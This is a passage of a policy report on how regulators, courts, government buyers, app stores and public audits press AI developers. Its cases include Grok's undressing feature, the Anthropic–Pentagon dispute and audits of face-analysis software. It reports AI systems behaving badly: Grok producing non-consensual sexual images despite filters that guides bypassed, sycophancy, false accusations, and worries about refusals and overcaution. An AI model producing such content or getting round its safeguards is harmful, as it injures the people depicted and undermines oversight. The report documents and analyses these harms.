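| Date | Regulators and courts | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | | xAI launches image editing |
| 5 January 2026 | The UK regulator Ofcom demands an explanation by 9 January | |
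| 9 January | | X limits Grok's image tools in public replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation into X | |
| By 15 January | | X restricts edits that put real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation into X | |
| 3 February | The UK's data protection regulator opens an investigation into X and xAI | |
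| 17 February | Ireland's data protection regulator announces an inquiry into X | |
| 26 March | A Dutch court orders X and xAI to stop Grok undressing people | |

The first restriction left the feature available to anyone who paid. The second applied to all users, including subscribers, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. X also said it had removed sexualised images of children and banned the users who had made them. The announcements describe changes to the system and action against accounts, but they don't show whether xAI also retrained the model.

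RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* reported that X replied to Ofcom by its deadline. X limited the tools to subscribers on the same day. The broader restriction came within days of the two national blocks and Ofcom's formal investigation. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks, after X promised stronger safeguards. This timing suggests that official pressure mattered, but newspapers around the world also covered the story, so the regulators' effect can't be separated from that of the press.

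### Tests of the restrictions

Harrison Dupré reports that X now says it "acted promptly", although the companies took weeks to get the problem under control. The evidence that the restrictions worked is mixed at best.

The Dutch organisation Offlimits, which helps victims of online abuse, sued X and xAI because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. The companies told the court that filters now rejected illegal requests. Offlimits answered with screenshots showing that Grok would still make sexualised images from a photo of a real person. Screenshots can't show how often the filters failed. But Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the court expected the companies to demonstrate that their measures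 were effective, and they had not done so.

On 26 March, 87 days after the feature launched, the court prohibited Grok from undressing people living in the Netherlands unless they have given explicit permission. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok can still do this, and both companies had to tell Offlimits, a victims' group, in writing how they had complied. Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has obtained such a written answer for anybody. The penalty is €100,000 a day for each company, up to a maximum of €10 million, which is reached after 100 days.

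In June the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may have been left over from before the restrictions, so they are stronger evidence of poor removal than of weak filters. But public guides to bypassing the filters were also circulating. In a filing to investors, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, many times the maximum Dutch penalty.

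According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom planned for its own researchers to test Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. The results could be the best independent evidence about the restrictions, but Ofcom did not include them in its October update on the case.

xAI also reports AI-generated child abuse images to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center has said that more than 90% of these reports are useless because they lack key information, Harrison Dupré writes. A victim might reasonably assume that such a report would help investigators find the person who made the image.

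### Which regulators can reach xAI?

Ofcom is investigating the social network X but not xAI, the developer of Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with one another, search services and pornography services. If a user creates an image in a private conversation with Grok and the chatbot doesn't search the internet, the Act generally doesn't apply unless the image is pornographic. Even then, the provider's duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although xAI also made the version on X.

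Data protection law reaches further in cases involving fake images. The British data protection regulator is investigating xAI and the development of Grok, including whether the company built in enough safeguards. The Dutch court accepted the case partly because xAI was the controller of the personal data in the images. Although data protection law did little for Holmen, it may therefore be one of the better ways for people targeted with fake images to reach a developer. It is easier to use filters to stop a tool from undressing people in images than to correct one false statement about a person in a model's output.

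None of these investigations has been fast. By 14 October, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. It narrowed the case to illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). During the investigation, Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately. The investigation clearly led to a change, but the fault wasn't the one that had prompted it.

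Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The slow procedure also protects companies, because X has the right to see the evidence and answer it before Ofcom makes a final decision.

The European Commission's case depends on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. One of them classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X* (2026). The documents may show what the company knew. American states have also sued, most recently Oregon and Virginia in November.

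### The European ban on "nudification"

The EU added a more direct prohibition to the AI Act in 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. Companies may no longer sell or offer an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers using such a system and generating child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

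The ban covers apps that advertise undressing, but it also requires providers to have adequate technical safeguards against such images, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). It could therefore apply to a general-purpose system like Grok. A victim no longer has to argue that the images violated data protection law or a platform's risk duties, and she can complain under Article 85.

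On the afternoon the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Most of these sites did not close voluntarily, though a count on the first day is little evidence of how well authorities will enforce the ban.

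The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. This is a practical place to start because an app store can remove an app even if its owner doesn't respond to letters. The model's original developer may be of little help if a site runs its own copy of an open-weight model.

### Too much power, or too few people to use it?

Blocking a service cuts off everyone who uses it. When Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, people could no longer use it for writing and research, as well as for making fake nudes. Ofcom says it is unlikely to ask for blocks routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. A short block until a company fixes a dangerous feature is easier to justify, especially when the feature may create thousands of new victims each day.

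A broad ban, like the threat of lawsuits, can also make developers too cautious. Nobody yet knows which safeguards count as "adequate", and a developer facing a fine of 7% of its turnover might refuse harmless edits of beach photos or medical pictures. That would be a loss, but a smaller one than refusing to answer medical questions. Few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photo. In September, xAI failed to overturn a similar ban in Minnesota, the first of its kind in the United States, according to Drimble's *Rechter VS handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden ondanks verzet Musk* (2026).

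The Dutch order protects people living in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it works worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives. If that is right, a judge in Amsterdam has set a rule for users in every country. This is welcome when the rule protects people from sexual abuse, but a government that wants to suppress criticism could use the same reasoning.

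Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. The ban is probably worth having because it removes some legal uncertainty. But she is right that a new law doesn't provide the staff to enforce it, and the US government is also pressing European regulators to treat American platforms more leniently.

Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, will again have to do much of the work. Its AI Office, which is supposed to help lead enforcement of the AI Act, was only five months old when the ban took effect.

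## Can buyers press developers on behalf of the people affected?

Unlike a regulator, a customer doesn't need a law to press a supplier, because it can threaten not to renew a contract. The employer that rejected Dana pays the vendor of its hiring software, and the vendor pays a developer. If the employer insisted on summaries that list every relevant job, the vendor would have a commercial reason to listen, and the developer might too. Governments buy AI on a far larger scale, and some now include requirements for the model itself in their contracts.

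### Where a buyer's leverage comes from

Suppose, using invented figures, that Dana's employer pays the vendor $50,000 a year. The vendor has 2,000 customers who each pay that much, and it spends 5% of its revenue on a language model, so it pays the developer $5 million a year.

| Threat | Vendor's yearly loss | Developer's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| One employer leaves | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| 200 employers leave together | $10 million | $500,000 |
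| The vendor switches to another model | None, if the new model works as well | $5 million |

No developer would retrain a model to keep $2,500 in revenue. The employer's best chance is to persuade the vendor to make the demand, or to join with other employers.

A buyer's threat to leave is also stronger when it can easily switch to another model. A vendor that can change models in a week can bargain harder than one that has spent a year adapting its product to a single model. US federal agencies have instructions to avoid such dependence. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, Vought (2025), *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, sets general rules for buying AI. The rules cover performance monitoring and protection against being locked in to one vendor, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial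 Intelligence in Government*.

Buyers have the most leverage before they sign a contract and when it comes up for renewal. Their leverage can grow if many of them insist on the same certificate, such as the US government's FedRAMP approval for the security of cloud services, because a supplier without it loses them all. But a security certificate doesn't show whether a model drops jobs from CVs.

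### How a contract term reaches the developer

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If the employer wants 30 days to test a new model before the vendor switches to it, the vendor can promise that only if the developer gives enough warning. In what lawyers call a "flowdown", a supplier has to put a customer's terms into its contracts with its own suppliers.

Anthropic told its customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). A vendor that spent the first month of those 61 days on its own tests could still have given the employer 30 days. If Anthropic had given only two weeks' notice, the vendor would have had to break its promise.

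### What US agencies must ask for

In December 2025 another memorandum, M-26-04, set requirements specifically for language models. It implements a presidential order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", whose two principles are that models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and that they must be politically neutral. Neither mentions discrimination against the people an agency makes decisions about.

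Under Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, an agency buying a model must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which the developer usually writes
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained the model, its known risks and its test results
- guides that help people use the product properly
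- a way for "end users" to send feedback about outputs that violate the two principles, for which a general inbox is enough

Agencies should treat the relevant requirements as essential to the contract, so that they can end it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They should also add the terms to existing contracts before extending them, if not sooner. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

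Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. For complaints, a bigger limitation is that agencies often buy through resellers. Vought acknowledges that what can be done to the product then depends on whether the developer will cooperate.

### Can the public use the feedback inbox?

The memorandum requires vendors to accept feedback from "end users" but doesn't define the term, so it gives members of the public no clear right to submit feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot on a government website a question could reasonably claim to be an end user. If an official uses a model to summarise a person's application for benefits, the applicant probably couldn't, because the official is the user.

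The other reporting route is narrower. Agencies must create a process for "agency users", meaning staff, to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency may open the process to everyone, and a vendor may read an email from a member of the public, but neither has to.

The public's official route is through the agency rather than the developer. According to the National Law Review, a companion memorandum, M-25-21, tells agencies to offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and to stop using "high-impact" AI that doesn't meet the memorandum's minimum requirements. If Dana had applied for a federal job, an appeal might get a person to read her CV. The developer would learn about the missing job only if the agency reported the error.

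### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, has gone further with an AI clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the clause as policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

The clause gives the government several rights that a private employer might wish it had. GSA's customers can run their own automated tests on the system as their staff use it, and can suspend its use at any time. If a contractor identifies a change that makes answers materially less truthful or weakens the model's safeguards, it must report the change within seven days. Before replacing a model, it must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the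 change is major. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

These rights are weaker further up the supply chain. As Zava points out, a contractor that doesn't control the model's retirement only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor model.

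Suppliers also won a significant change in who has to accept the terms. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the June draft would have applied to developers outside the main contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The objection is reasonable, since a developer may not know that a contractor has downloaded its model. Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". In the final version, the only subcontractors that have to accept the terms are those that handle government data.

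That makes sense for protecting secrets, the clause's main purpose, but not for correcting a model. A developer whose model runs on a cloud host's computers may handle no government data, so it could argue that the clause doesn't apply to it, even though only the developer can retrain the model.

Confidentiality can also stop a correction from reaching other users. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), counted a model's answers as government data and barred suppliers from using feedback that contained such data for anything except the contract. If an official had reported a dangerous answer word for word, the developer could not have used the report to improve the model for anyone else. The final text requires suppliers to delete specially trained versions of a model when the contract closes, unless the government directs otherwise, so a correction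 that an agency paid for may be lost.

### Templates for cities and for Europe

A small city has little hope of negotiating with a large developer alone. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, now includes hundreds of American public agencies. It publishes a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet where vendors describe a system's purpose, training data, performance and known biases. If enough cities ask for the same sheet, a vendor can fill it in once for all of them, and would lose many customers by refusing.

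The European Commission published updated model contract clauses for public buyers in March 2025, building on terms that the city of Amsterdam had written. The clauses are voluntary and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

| | GovAI Coalition templates | EU model clauses | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | American state and local agencies | European public bodies | US federal agencies buying through GSA |
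| Must buyers use them? | No | No | Yes, where the clause applies |
| Main benefit to the buyer | Comparable information about products | Terms that match the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Notice of changes and a right to test |
| Benefit to an affected person | Information, if the agency publishes it | Help with explaining an individual decision | None directly |

The European clauses offer the most to someone in Dana's position. If a public body asks, the supplier must help it explain to an affected person how the system reached a particular result. But the person has to go through the public body, and the supplier may need information from a developer that never signed the clauses.

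There is little evidence that either set of templates has been adopted. An agency's membership of the coalition doesn't prove that it uses the coalition's terms, and there is little public evidence of large developers signing or rejecting them. San José publishes a register of the AI systems it uses, so residents can at least find out what the city has bought.

The objections to GSA's clause are better documented. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all had major concerns about the June draft. GSA then removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". It also set a cap of 25% of the affected order on what a contractor pays towards shutting down a system after a termination for cause. If suppliers can get concessions from the US government, a city should expect them to bargain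 hard.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the largest public dispute between a buyer and a developer, the developer, rather than the buyer, sought limits to protect other people. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

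In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. In March he designated the company a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this timeline from the court's opinion.

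The department argued that it could not depend on software whose maker might restrict it. Anthropic can change the model's safeguards and weights, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Officials said this made them doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that they had misunderstood the episode and said it had no remote "kill switch".

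Anthropic defended the limits by arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company accused the government of punishing it for its views on AI safety.

Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have reached different results:

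- On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a broader 2018 law by two votes to one. It held that a supplier can be a risk without bad motives, and that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

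The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. It reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever. Judge Henderson, who dissented, read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

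On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

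The department had a reasonable concern about reliability. Soldiers are affected people too, and software that refuses a task mid-operation could get them killed. There is also a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful weapons to use. But the department could have dealt with both concerns by buying from someone else. The label went further by restricting what other contractors could use for Pentagon work. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the original contract.

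The people the two prohibitions would protect had no part in the negotiations, and Anthropic's surveillance limit covered only Americans. A company can also loosen its own terms, as Anthropic already had for this buyer. A law against mass surveillance would protect people more dependably, because a contract clause lasts only until the next contract.

### Has a buyer ever got a model changed?

At least one developer is known to have changed its models for a buyer. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. Anthropic said it built them using feedback from those agencies, and that they refuse less often when working with classified material. It did not change Claude for everyone else.

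There is no comparable public example of a buyer getting a developer to change a model to protect people outside the contract. Developers rarely publish what customers request, so buyers may have asked for such changes privately. But a buyer can usually get what it needs from a change to the system around the model or from another model, without waiting for retraining.

GSA's first draft took the same approach. It would have barred a model from refusing government requests because of the supplier's own policies, without requiring anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. In June, GSA also pulled back from demanding a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

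### App stores as gatekeepers

Apple and Google have leverage over app makers similar to a buyer's, because an app maker that breaks their app store rules can lose access to most phone users. Since early 2024, Google Play has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Google says app makers should use the reports to improve their filters and moderation.

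The reports go to the company that publishes the app, which is OpenAI for the ChatGPT app and the vendor for Leo's homework app. Google's rule doesn't require the vendor to forward Leo's report to OpenAI or to answer him. Leo may also be unsure whether the wrong dose of a painkiller counts as "offensive". The rule is still valuable because it applies to thousands of small companies at once.

Since November 2025, Apple has required apps in its App Store to disclose when they share personal data with another company's AI, and to get the user's permission. Users may therefore learn that another company's model is involved before anything goes wrong.

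An app store's rules do little for people who don't have the app. A girl whose classmate made a fake nude image of her can't use a report button in the app on his phone. She can report the app to the store, which could remove it, but the same service may still be available on a website.

### Would Dana's employer speak for her?

Buyers are most likely to complain about faults that cost them money. Some of those faults also harm applicants, but many don't.

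| Fault in the hiring software | Effect on the applicant | Effect on the employer | Would the employer complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries are slow or expensive | Little | Higher costs | Yes |
| A summary invents a qualification | May get an undeserved interview | A wasted interview or a bad hire | Yes, once someone notices |
| A summary leaves out a relevant job | May lose the job | Usually small, because someone else can fill the post | Unlikely |
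| Summaries play down older applicants' experience | Unfair rejections | Legal risk if someone proves it | Perhaps |

Suppose 500 people apply for one post and the summaries leave out a relevant past job for 25 of them, including Dana, who would have been the best choice. The employer hires someone nearly as good and loses little, but Dana loses the post. The recruiter also meets people the software overrates but never those it underrates, so his complaints to the vendor could make the software stricter without making it fairer to Dana.

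The employer does have some reason to care, because it wants good staff and discrimination can lead to a lawsuit. It could ask for a right like the one in GSA's clause and test the product as its recruiters use it. If the software left out a relevant job in 5% of summaries, people who compared 200 rejected CVs with their summaries would find about ten cases, which would give the vendor and the developer a pattern to investigate.

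But the results could also become evidence against the employer. A manager who suspects a problem may prefer not to look, especially if the software saves money. Discrimination law can only partly correct this, because it gives the employer a reason to avoid bias against protected groups but no reason to avoid random omissions like Dana's.

A better contract would let applicants see and correct their own summaries before a recruiter makes a decision. This is technically possible, and Dana would spot the missing three years at once. But the employer would have to spend time on the corrections, most of them from people it was never going to hire.

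## When does pressure work, across many cases?

A single success, such as OpenAI's suspension of Kumma's maker, doesn't show how often pressure works, because journalists rarely write about complaints that lead nowhere. Researchers have therefore compared many cases. One team traced 43 disputes in detail, and another used a language model to sort thousands of news reports. Both relied on what companies and journalists made public. Only an older series of tests on face-analysis software measured whether the products changed.

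### Forty-three disputes

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 disputes in which someone made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "sue", which returned 296 results, and added cases from news reports and two earlier academic studies. They removed duplicates, which left 87 candidates, then screened and coded these until further cases revealed nothing new.

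The organisations under pressure included governments, schools and employers as well as AI companies. They usually resisted, and the researchers sorted their responses into six kinds. The numbers below come from counting the codes in the paper's appendix. A case can have several codes, and one case has a code with no explanation in the key.

| Response | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the algorithm | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | 20 |
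| Avoid scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret | 16 |
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | 15 |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at an eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | 15 |
| Restrict who can object | Clearview AI, a face-recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it | 9 |
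| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a €32 million French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice | 5 or 6 |

Pi and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of outcome, and again a case can have more than one.

| Outcome | What it includes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Compensation, restored benefits or corrected grades | 7 |
| System | Repair of the AI system (5 cases) or its abandonment (16) | 21 |
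| Structural | A new law, policy or way of running the service | 15 |
| Minimal or unresolved | A symbolic response, no response, or a dispute that is still open | 20 |

Thirty of the 43 disputes produced at least one individual, system or structural outcome. This rate can't be generalised to all complaints, because the cases had to be public enough to leave a record, and one of the two academic sources, by Johnson and colleagues, was a study of algorithms that organisations had abandoned. Of the 14 cases for which the appendix cites that study, eight ended in abandonment, compared with eight of the other 29.

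Some of the codes are also doubtful. The appendix records a technical repair in a lawsuit over Google's search suggestions, although the terms of the settlement are secret, according to its summary of the case.

### How many cases involved generative models?

Only nine of the 43 cases clearly concern generative AI, including the Hollywood writers' strike, the Character.AI lawsuits and disputes over fake nude images. Three more involve chatbots, including Air Canada's, that may not have used generative AI.

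Six of these 12 disputes challenged Character Technologies, OpenAI, Anthropic or the AI industry as a whole. One led Character.AI to restrict use by minors, and another led Anthropic to pay authors and destroy pirated books. Two are unresolved. The other two, a hunger strike outside Anthropic and an open letter asking developers to pause, achieved little or nothing.

None of the 12 summaries describes a company retraining a model in response to pressure. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, may have come closest. It withdrew its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021 after the bot produced hate speech, and released a new version in 2022.

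### Five factors

Pi and colleagues identified five factors that recur in the histories of these disputes:

- **Clear harm and a clear culprit.** People were more likely to get a remedy when they could trace the harm to one organisation. The discrimination case against Workday, the hiring-software vendor, is unresolved partly because the alleged harm is spread over thousands of applicants and many employers.
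- **Allies and publicity.** Survivors of deepfake abuse and campaign groups together helped to win a federal law against it.
- **A cheap alternative.** Britain could drop its exam algorithm within days because it could use teachers' grades instead.
- **Someone who can enforce the result.** Authorities in four EU countries fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million for misusing personal data. The company has largely avoided paying by arguing that European law doesn't reach it.
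- **How the challengers define the problem.** When Idaho refused to reveal its formula, the people whose care budgets it had cut argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to object. That argument succeeded.

The factors matter at different times. The Idaho claimants sued in 2012 and won a settlement in 2017 that required a new system. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays, and the work was still unfinished in 2026. The claimants won the settlement because the harm was clear and their argument was good, but they then needed someone to enforce it.

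This account is plausible, and it fits OpenAI's quick reversal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The fault was obvious, one company was responsible for it, and the previous model was ready to use. Dana's complaint has almost none of these advantages, although a recruiter could read her CV.

But the researchers derived the factors from the same 43 cases they are supposed to explain. They knew how each dispute had ended, which makes it easy to find a reason for the outcome. To test the factors, someone would have to score new disputes at the start and see whether the scores predict the results.

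### Nearly 10,000 incident entries

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study. It covers 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, with one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed every action that the article said was taken after the incident. It found none for 2,803 entries, some of which may not have described an incident.

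The model then gave each remaining entry up to five labels from a list of 32, which the researchers had grouped into eight categories. A formatting error eliminated nine entries, leaving 6,893.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries, depending on the database |
|---|---|
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Action by courts, police, regulators or legislators | 34–45% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a system or feature | 20–25% |
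| Compensation, or limits on selling the product | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

The row on restrictions has the closest figure to a share for technical change, but it combines system changes with decisions to stop using a product. Retraining belongs to a separate category, technical controls, which is missing because the paper gives shares per entry only for the types of response that the researchers added to an older list.

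The legal figure needs care too, because it includes lawsuits that plaintiffs have filed but not won. If a family sues a developer, the lawsuit counts as a response to the incident even if the developer changes nothing. In this report, such a lawsuit is a form of pressure, not a result of pressure.

Two people checked the model's labels by labelling 300 entries without seeing its choices. Agreement between two labellers was the number of labels they both used divided by the number that at least one of them used. The two people scored 0.66 with each other, and the model scored 0.76 and 0.81 with them, so the model was about as consistent as a person. But the people and the model had only the names of the labels, without definitions, so they could agree and still misapply a category.

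Entries can be mislabelled. The entry on Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murder, is labelled as a case of restricting a system, but the restriction reported in the article was Apple's suspension of a different product, a tool that summarised news.

Popchanovska and colleagues state that they recorded reported responses and did not measure whether those responses worked. Their data also don't establish that a company did what it announced. Because they used the first article linked to each incident, they miss later changes. Their entry on Adam Raine's death includes OpenAI's plans for better protections but not the retraining OpenAI reported two months later.

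### Why do the two studies disagree about denial?

Denial of responsibility or harm appears in 26 of the 43 disputes (60%) that Pi and colleagues studied, but in only about 4% of the entries that Popchanovska and colleagues classified. The gap comes mostly from how the researchers collected their evidence. Pi and colleagues chose open conflicts, followed them for years and read court documents, where denials by companies are common. Popchanovska and colleagues usually had one early article per incident, and a company that says nothing rarely makes the news. The 4% is therefore probably too low, and the 60% can't be applied to ordinary complaints.

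### Naming companies in public

The face-analysis tests began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, classified photographs of members of parliament as male or female. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named the companies publicly the following February.

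*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |

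All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

The design avoids several problems that Leo would have with his homework app. The researchers bought access as an app maker would, so they tested the companies' software without a vendor's instructions in between. They used the same photographs both times and had not given them to the companies, so the companies couldn't prepare for those faces.

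Even so, the study doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The first test also took place seven months before the companies heard about it, so some of the improvement may date from that period. Kairos was also under some pressure, since its chief executive had publicly discussed *Gender Shades*.

### Companies improved what the auditors had tested

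A later test strengthens the case. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues used photographs of 80 celebrities to test products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks (*Saving Face*, 2020). Researchers had already publicly criticised Microsoft and Amazon for how their products classified gender, but nobody had publicly tested Clarifai's. The figures show the gap in accuracy between the groups that each product handled best and worst.

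| Company | Gap in classifying gender | Gap in estimating age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on the task for which researchers had criticised them, but a very large one in age estimation, which had attracted no such attention. If they had been improving at everything, their age estimates should have become fairer too. The pattern is hard to explain without the audits, but it is not proof, because age is harder to estimate and there is no earlier measurement of the age gap.

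It also shows that a company can respond to a public audit by fixing the published fault and leaving similar ones alone. Raji and colleagues add that classifying people's gender can itself harm transgender and non-binary people, so improving the software's accuracy was not necessarily the best use of the pressure.

No one seems to have run an equivalent study of language or image models, naming some developers, leaving out others and then testing them all again. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's own before-and-after results for conversations about suicide and Offlimits' screenshots of Grok. Such a study would be harder to run because a chatbot's answers vary and its developer may replace the model every few months.

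### Why the cause is hard to identify

Companies usually face several kinds of pressure at once. Pi and colleagues attribute Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors to media scrutiny and regulators in one passage, and to the coordinated lawsuits in another. Both explanations may be right, but without knowing which pressure mattered more, it is hard to decide whether to hire a lawyer or call a journalist.

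Developers also plan changes in private. OpenAI, for example, says it was planning changes to its rules on contacting the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened. Comparing only the public dates may therefore overstate the effect of public anger. A developer may also want to exaggerate the effect of pressure so that it looks responsive to its users, or play it down so that it doesn't have to admit in court that a lawsuit exposed a fault.

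Studies based on news reports miss fixes that companies make quietly, so a complaint that worked can look like a failure. News reports can also make pressure look more effective than it was when a company announces a change and never makes it. After one audit covered in *AI auditing* (2024), a review of audits, Facebook promised an advertising system that respected civil rights. The reviewers found no information on whether Facebook had introduced it.

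### Evidence that would separate the causes

A dated history of model versions would rule out some explanations for a change. For example, a newly trained model released two days after a complaint was almost certainly in development before the complaint. The history would have to record both when the developer decided on a change and when it released the change. Outsiders rarely see the decision date unless a court orders the developer to hand over its documents.

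While an old version of a model remains available, a researcher can also put the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day, using the access that developers sell to app makers. If only the old version gives the dangerous answer, the model has changed. If both give it but ChatGPT no longer does, OpenAI has probably added a filter or an instruction.

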